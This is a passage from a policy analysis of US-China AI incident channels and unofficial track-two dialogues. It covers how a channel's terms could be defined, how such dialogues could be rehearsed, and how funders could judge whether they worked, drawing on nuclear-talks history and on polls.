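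Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

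The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither KJZZ's nor VOA's account of the results mentions an exchange of testing methods.

Bessent's account of the military understanding shows how much drafting remains. In remarks quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone choosing its route might fall under the first phrase but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that officials still have to decide what counts as major and how much human involvement is enough. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts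 have worked on this kind of question for years.

The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade will take up some of their time, because they have tariff cuts to complete and their trade truce expires on 10 January. The US Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened to retaliate.

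### What the incident channel lacks

Two governments can install a secure line in a few weeks, but they need longer to decide when to use it. Most of those decisions are not settled in the published record.

| Missing piece | What unofficial talks could prepare | What governments must do |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Sample cases sorted into categories, with terms in both languages | Adopt the wording |
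| A threshold for an alert | A list of cases on which experts disagree | Decide how much they are willing to reveal |
| People at each end | A job description and a rehearsal | Appoint staff and give them authority |
| Reports from companies | A short form, tested with developers | Require companies to report |
| A way to show that an attack was accidental | A list of evidence that experts would find convincing | Release the evidence |

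The scope of the channel has shifted from one statement to the next. Bessent's proposal in New York concerned national security, the summit texts referred to AI incidents in general, and his November speech was about "serious" ones. Investment fund founder Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. A stolen model is especially awkward, because the government that lost it might suspect the one it was supposed to alert.

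Experts can explore the threshold for an alert without revealing secrets. Suppose a host gives an American team and a Chinese team the same 20 invented cases and asks each, separately, which ones deserve an alert. Each team picks nine, and six cases appear on both lists. The teams therefore agree on 14 cases, six that need an alert and eight that do not. Chance could account for much of this agreement, since two teams that each picked nine cases at random would agree on about ten. The six disputed cases are the most valuable result, because they show officials where the threshold's wording needs work.

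Paul Triolo told VOA that the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. An engineer who receives an alert at night also needs to know when to wake a minister. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. A rehearsal could test whether this would happen. The future staff should ideally take part, although the host might have to invite likely candidates before either government had appointed anyone.

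The biggest delay may occur before a message reaches any government. In a hypothetical exercise, a company might take six hours to confirm that its agent was responsible and 12 more to clear a statement with its lawyers, and the ministry might take another eight to decide whether to send an alert. By then, 26 hours would have passed since the company first suspected a problem, and a faster line between Washington and Beijing would hardly help. Developers could find such delays by practising together, but a company that wanted to stay silent would still need a legal reason to speak. A company may also take weeks to notice an incident, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

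Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises a harder problem. If an AI agent entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would persuade the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The players in the Thailand exercise had the same difficulty. Experts could agree in advance on what a first message should contain, such as the agent's start time, its task, the addresses it used and proof that the company had shut it down. The receiving government could check some of these details against its own records. They would make an honest explanation easier to believe but would not prove it, because a state disguising an attack could prepare the same message.

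### What unofficial talks cannot do

Private experts can recommend wording for the channel, but they cannot order a company to report, appoint the staff or promise that anyone will answer. They also cannot settle the dispute over chips, which affects how far each government trusts the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

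Modest steps are still possible. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested to VOA that the governments start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Scott Kennedy told KPBS that unofficial talks can help policymakers understand the other side's red lines, how it makes decisions and how it might react in different situations. An official preparing for the next round could use that information even if the experts had not reached any agreement.

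Participants should be careful about using their private contacts during an emergency. A professor in Beijing who receives a reassuring message from a former American official cannot tell whether it comes from the White House, and the message may contradict the official alert. The host can set a rule beforehand that participants will not speak for their governments during an incident and will direct questions to the official contacts.

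## Judging whether a channel worked

A foundation or ministry that pays for private talks on AI incidents must eventually decide whether to keep paying. One session of an unofficial dialogue usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge, which makes and advises on charitable grants, has supported several US-China dialogues, including the one Brookings runs with Tsinghua. It admits that self-promotion makes some claims of success hard to evaluate.

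### Why success is hard to show

Officials seldom record that an idea came from a closed meeting, and participants have usually promised not to say who proposed it. Historians are still looking for evidence about the effects of Pugwash and Oslo decades later, and a funder deciding on next year's grant has much less evidence than they do.

Most accounts of unofficial talks come from people who organised them or took part. They know what happened, but they also want more invitations and grants. Even a careful account may give only one side's view. In a 2026 report on US-China relations, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP) recommended high-level channels for AI-related incidents. NCAFP stated that the report contained the authors' own notes and was not a consensus document, so readers cannot tell whether any Chinese expert supported the idea.

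Success can also mean that nothing happens. Suppose a dialogue aims to prevent a crisis that would otherwise have a 5% chance of occurring each year. Even without the dialogue, there would be about a 90% chance of two years passing without a crisis (0.95 × 0.95), so two such years are very weak evidence that the dialogue helped.

### Four methods and what they can show

An evaluator can ask participants the same questions before the first meeting and after the last. Founders Pledge cites a review of many psychological studies that found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact with another group and prejudice against it, which means contact accounts for about 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge doubts that results from settings such as student housing apply to rival states and does not rely on them. Friendlier feelings are a poor measure of success, because learning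 that the other side is dishonest can be useful. A better test would be to ask each team to predict how the other would respond to an invented incident, and check whether the predictions became more accurate.

The evaluator can also look for transfer by comparing a dialogue's proposals with later official documents, though any resemblance may come from a common source. The comparison is more informative if it includes proposals that nobody adopted. NCAFP's *Lessons Learned from the U.S.-China S&ED* used thousands of documents and dozens of interviews to trace what became of nearly 1,000 commitments that the two governments made in official talks between 2010 and 2016. The host of an unofficial dialogue could keep a similar list of its recommendations from the first day.

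A third method is to trace a decision step by step, finding out who drafted it, what they had read and when they changed their minds. Dates alone can disprove a claim of influence. For example, Amodei's speech at the United Nations could not have inspired Bessent's proposal, which came earlier. Proving influence is harder and usually requires help from the officials involved.

Finally, the evaluator can compare cases with and without unofficial talks. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompanied it. For example, if official mediation alone succeeded in 40% of cases, the combination would succeed in 48%. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence because people may start unofficial talks mainly in conflicts that are easier to settle.

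### RAND's study of two regions

In *Talking to the Enemy*, a RAND Corporation study, Dalia Dassa Kaye (2007) compared unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She distinguished three stages: participants learn new ideas about security, they spread those ideas to legislators, journalists and the public, and then governments change their policies.

In the Middle East, about 750 people, including an estimated 200 from the military, took part in roughly 100 track-two events during the 1990s. Kaye found that many learned a common vocabulary, which senior Iranian advisers and Egyptian officials later used in speeches. Ideas from the talks also influenced parts of the Israel-Jordan peace treaty. But few ideas spread beyond the participants, who feared a hostile reaction at home, and some participants came away with a worse opinion of their adversary.

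In South Asia, India and Pakistan adopted several measures that experts had first discussed unofficially, including an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. This is stronger evidence than a speech because the governments accepted specific obligations. But it does not show that the South Asian hosts did better work. Kaye points out that the South Asian public was more open to reconciliation, and that India and Pakistan already had diplomatic relations, while many Arab governments still refused to recognise Israel.

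Kaye also found that unofficial talks are hardest to hold when tensions are high and people need them most. Dialogues and good relations therefore tend to occur together even if the dialogues have no effect.

RAND researchers later reviewed the track-two dialogues between the United States and China and concluded that growing mistrust was stifling the dialogues' impact. They recommended a new dialogue on long-term coexistence. Their conclusion about mistrust fits Kaye's findings, but the same mistrust is a reason to doubt that another dialogue would do better.

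### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with China

Americans and Chinese met 22 times between 2004 and 2019 to discuss nuclear policy, with half the meetings in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $227,000 a meeting. After the agency withdrew, about a dozen experts from each country reviewed the results at an online workshop. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) contains papers by two Americans and two Chinese.

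Brad Roberts, who attended most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them, lists ten gains and four disappointments. For instance, the Americans learned the logic of China's nuclear strategy, and both countries trained younger experts. But the participants never agreed on what might destabilise the nuclear relationship, and they failed to bring about official talks.

Roberts considers the series a success that exceeded expectations. He also writes that it began without clearly defined objectives, so its results can't be measured against any. He counts informing US policy as a gain, yet says elsewhere that US policy did not adapt to what the Americans had learned. Both statements can be true if officials read the findings but did not act on them, though a funder might not want to pay for that outcome.

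The agency judged the same meetings differently. It saw fewer new insights from each meeting, fewer senior Chinese officers attending, and no sign that China would agree to official talks. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to the review, gives another reason for the lower attendance, one that a headcount alone would not have shown. Chinese participants had trouble getting US visas, and American officials harassed several of them at airports.

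### Did unofficial talks produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

An evaluator can test Jack Shanahan's claim that the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons would have been impossible without years of unofficial talks. Founders Pledge identifies the hosts of his Thailand group as INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and contributed €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks.

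For Shanahan to be right, four things would have to be true:

- unofficial talks covered human control of nuclear weapons before November 2024;
- their conclusions reached the people who prepared the statement;
- those conclusions changed what at least one government was willing to say;
- the two governments would not have agreed without them.

The record supports the first of these well. Tsinghua's interim report shows that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the same principle. A January 2024 Brookings article also recommended that the official AI talks cover human control of nuclear weapons, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

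There is less evidence for the second. Shanahan's group had contacts at the Pentagon, and its Chinese members were close to their government. But no published document connects either dialogue to the people who drafted the statement.

The third condition depends mainly on China, because human control was already the Biden administration's position, according to Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). China's statement in support of human control was its first, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At a press briefing after Biden and Xi met, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan how Beijing had come to change its position, since it had recently refused to sign a similar international text in Seoul. Sullivan replied that he "can't speak to their decision-making" and added only that the two sides did not have this agreement at their 2023 summit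 in Woodside (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

China's refusal to sign in Seoul is some evidence against Shanahan's account. If years of discussion had already convinced Beijing, one might expect it to have signed. A change of position within a few months looks more like bargaining before a summit. But China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to give its assurance directly to the United States.

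Official diplomacy is a rival explanation for the 2024 statement. Washington had been promoting voluntary rules for military AI since February 2023, and Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) already discussed nuclear command as a likely topic that November. The statement was also easy to agree to. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control but included no way to verify it. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Biden was about to leave office and wanted to secure what progress he could.

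Agreement among experts is not enough to persuade the Chinese government. Roberts reports that Chinese nuclear experts apparently all advised their leaders to accept an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, but the Communist Party refused.

Unofficial talks may well have made the principle familiar and supplied some of the language, but nothing published shows that the agreement was "only possible" because of them. Evidence that a Chinese official used a paper from one of the dialogues while preparing the summit would greatly strengthen Shanahan's claim.

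### Kimmel's poll

In Jay Kimmel's 2026 poll, veterans of official talks with China expected less from future official talks on AI than people involved in unofficial talks did. He questioned only 13 people, seven of whom were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial talks. He found the officials through his professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals.

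Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 for value and again for feasibility. When Kimmel combined the two scores, four of the 12 topics led:

- models that could help someone build chemical, biological or similar weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel recalls three failures that help explain the former officials' pessimism. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In 2015 the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets to gain a commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge what an intrusion was for. Kimmel does not say whether the people he polled gave the same examples.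 All three failures involved official channels, so they are more of a warning for the new AI incident line than for unofficial talks.

The sample is too small for precise conclusions. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 5, that group's average would have risen by 0.43 points. The same change by one person in the group of six would have raised that group's average by 0.5. The former negotiators were all American and all known to Kimmel, and Chinese negotiators might have ranked the topics differently. For comparison, *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) questioned dozens of former officials and China specialists about US-China relations. Kimmel's poll can help a host choose which topics to try first, but it cannot be used to estimate the odds that talks will succeed.

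### The case against unofficial talks

Critics complain that the same people meet year after year and repeat themselves. Roberts found some truth in this, but part of the repetition came from explaining old issues to newcomers, so replacing the regulars would have led to more repetition. Yao thinks meeting nearly the same people each time built trust and improved the advice both governments received. A host can keep a core group and brief new members separately. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and recommends including conservatives so that the talks can survive a change of government.

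A more serious charge is that talks replace action. American officials came to fear that China was using the nuclear series as a permanent substitute for official talks. But two attempts to start official talks had failed before the series began, so it cannot have been the original obstacle. By late 2020, ending the series had not led China to join official talks.

Governments use unofficial talks to gather information. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect this and brief their officials afterwards. Even the speaking order can show whose opinion matters. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, defended official AI talks on similar grounds. She said they help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which gives Chinese engineers little reason to speak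 freely. The usual defence, that both sides learn something, is less persuasive if one side learns much more, and some American experts thought China had gained more from the nuclear talks, including better arguments against US policy.

One side can also use the talks to spread its message. Chinese experts spent years explaining that China would never use nuclear weapons first and did not want a large arsenal. Yao counts it as progress that the Americans stopped questioning whether the no-first-use policy was genuine. But by 2020 China was expanding its arsenal faster, and Roberts wondered whether the restraint he had heard about still guided its plans. The Chinese experts may have described the policy honestly before their leaders changed it. Founders Pledge recommends checking such claims against other sources, like satellite images, but acknowledges that this is hard to do for software.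 Participants in AI talks would need records from the developer or the victim instead.

### A checklist after two years

The last column of the table applies six questions to an invented dialogue. In it, engineers from two American and two Chinese developers have met officials from three countries six times in two years, at a total cost of $1.2 million.

| Question | Sign of success | Reason to stop | Invented dialogue |
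|---|---|---|---|
| Did the host set a goal in advance? | A written goal and a starting measurement | The goal changes to fit the results | Yes: faster warnings to foreign governments |
| Do participants discuss real failures? | Developers bring cases and records | Only invented cases after two years | One American near miss, no Chinese case |
| Has anyone used the results? | An official or engineer can point to a changed rule or procedure | Nobody outside the talks can name a use | Two developers adopted a warning form, but no government has |
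| Are the right people attending? | Engineers and officials who can act keep coming | They send substitutes, and the host cannot fix the cause | One Chinese developer sent no engineers to the last two meetings |
| Has an outsider checked? | A reviewer whom the host did not choose interviews users and sceptics | The host refuses a review | A reviewer interviewed ten officials, and three had used the talks' advice |
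| Have the talks caused harm? | Developers still file reports and warn victims on time | Someone uses the talks to delay a report or a necessary rule | The reviewer found no such case |

Before the first meeting, the host rehearsed an incident with each developer and measured how long a warning took to reach a foreign government. The average fell from 30 hours to 12 over two years. Over the same period, the average for two similar developers outside the talks fell from 30 hours to 20. New reporting laws might explain ten hours of the improvement in each group, which leaves eight hours that the talks might explain. That estimate may be too high, because the developers that joined may have been keener to improve, or too low, if the outsiders copied the participants' methods.

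These results justify another year of funding but not an open-ended commitment. The funder could tell the host that the money will stop after 12 months unless a Chinese developer presents a case of its own, however minor, and at least one government tries out the warning form. The funder should first find out why the Chinese engineers stopped coming, because if visas were the problem, the talks should move rather than end. If a developer used the talks to delay a legally required report, the funder should stop paying for them at once. It could still pay someone to keep the emergency contact list current, which would cost far less than another meeting.
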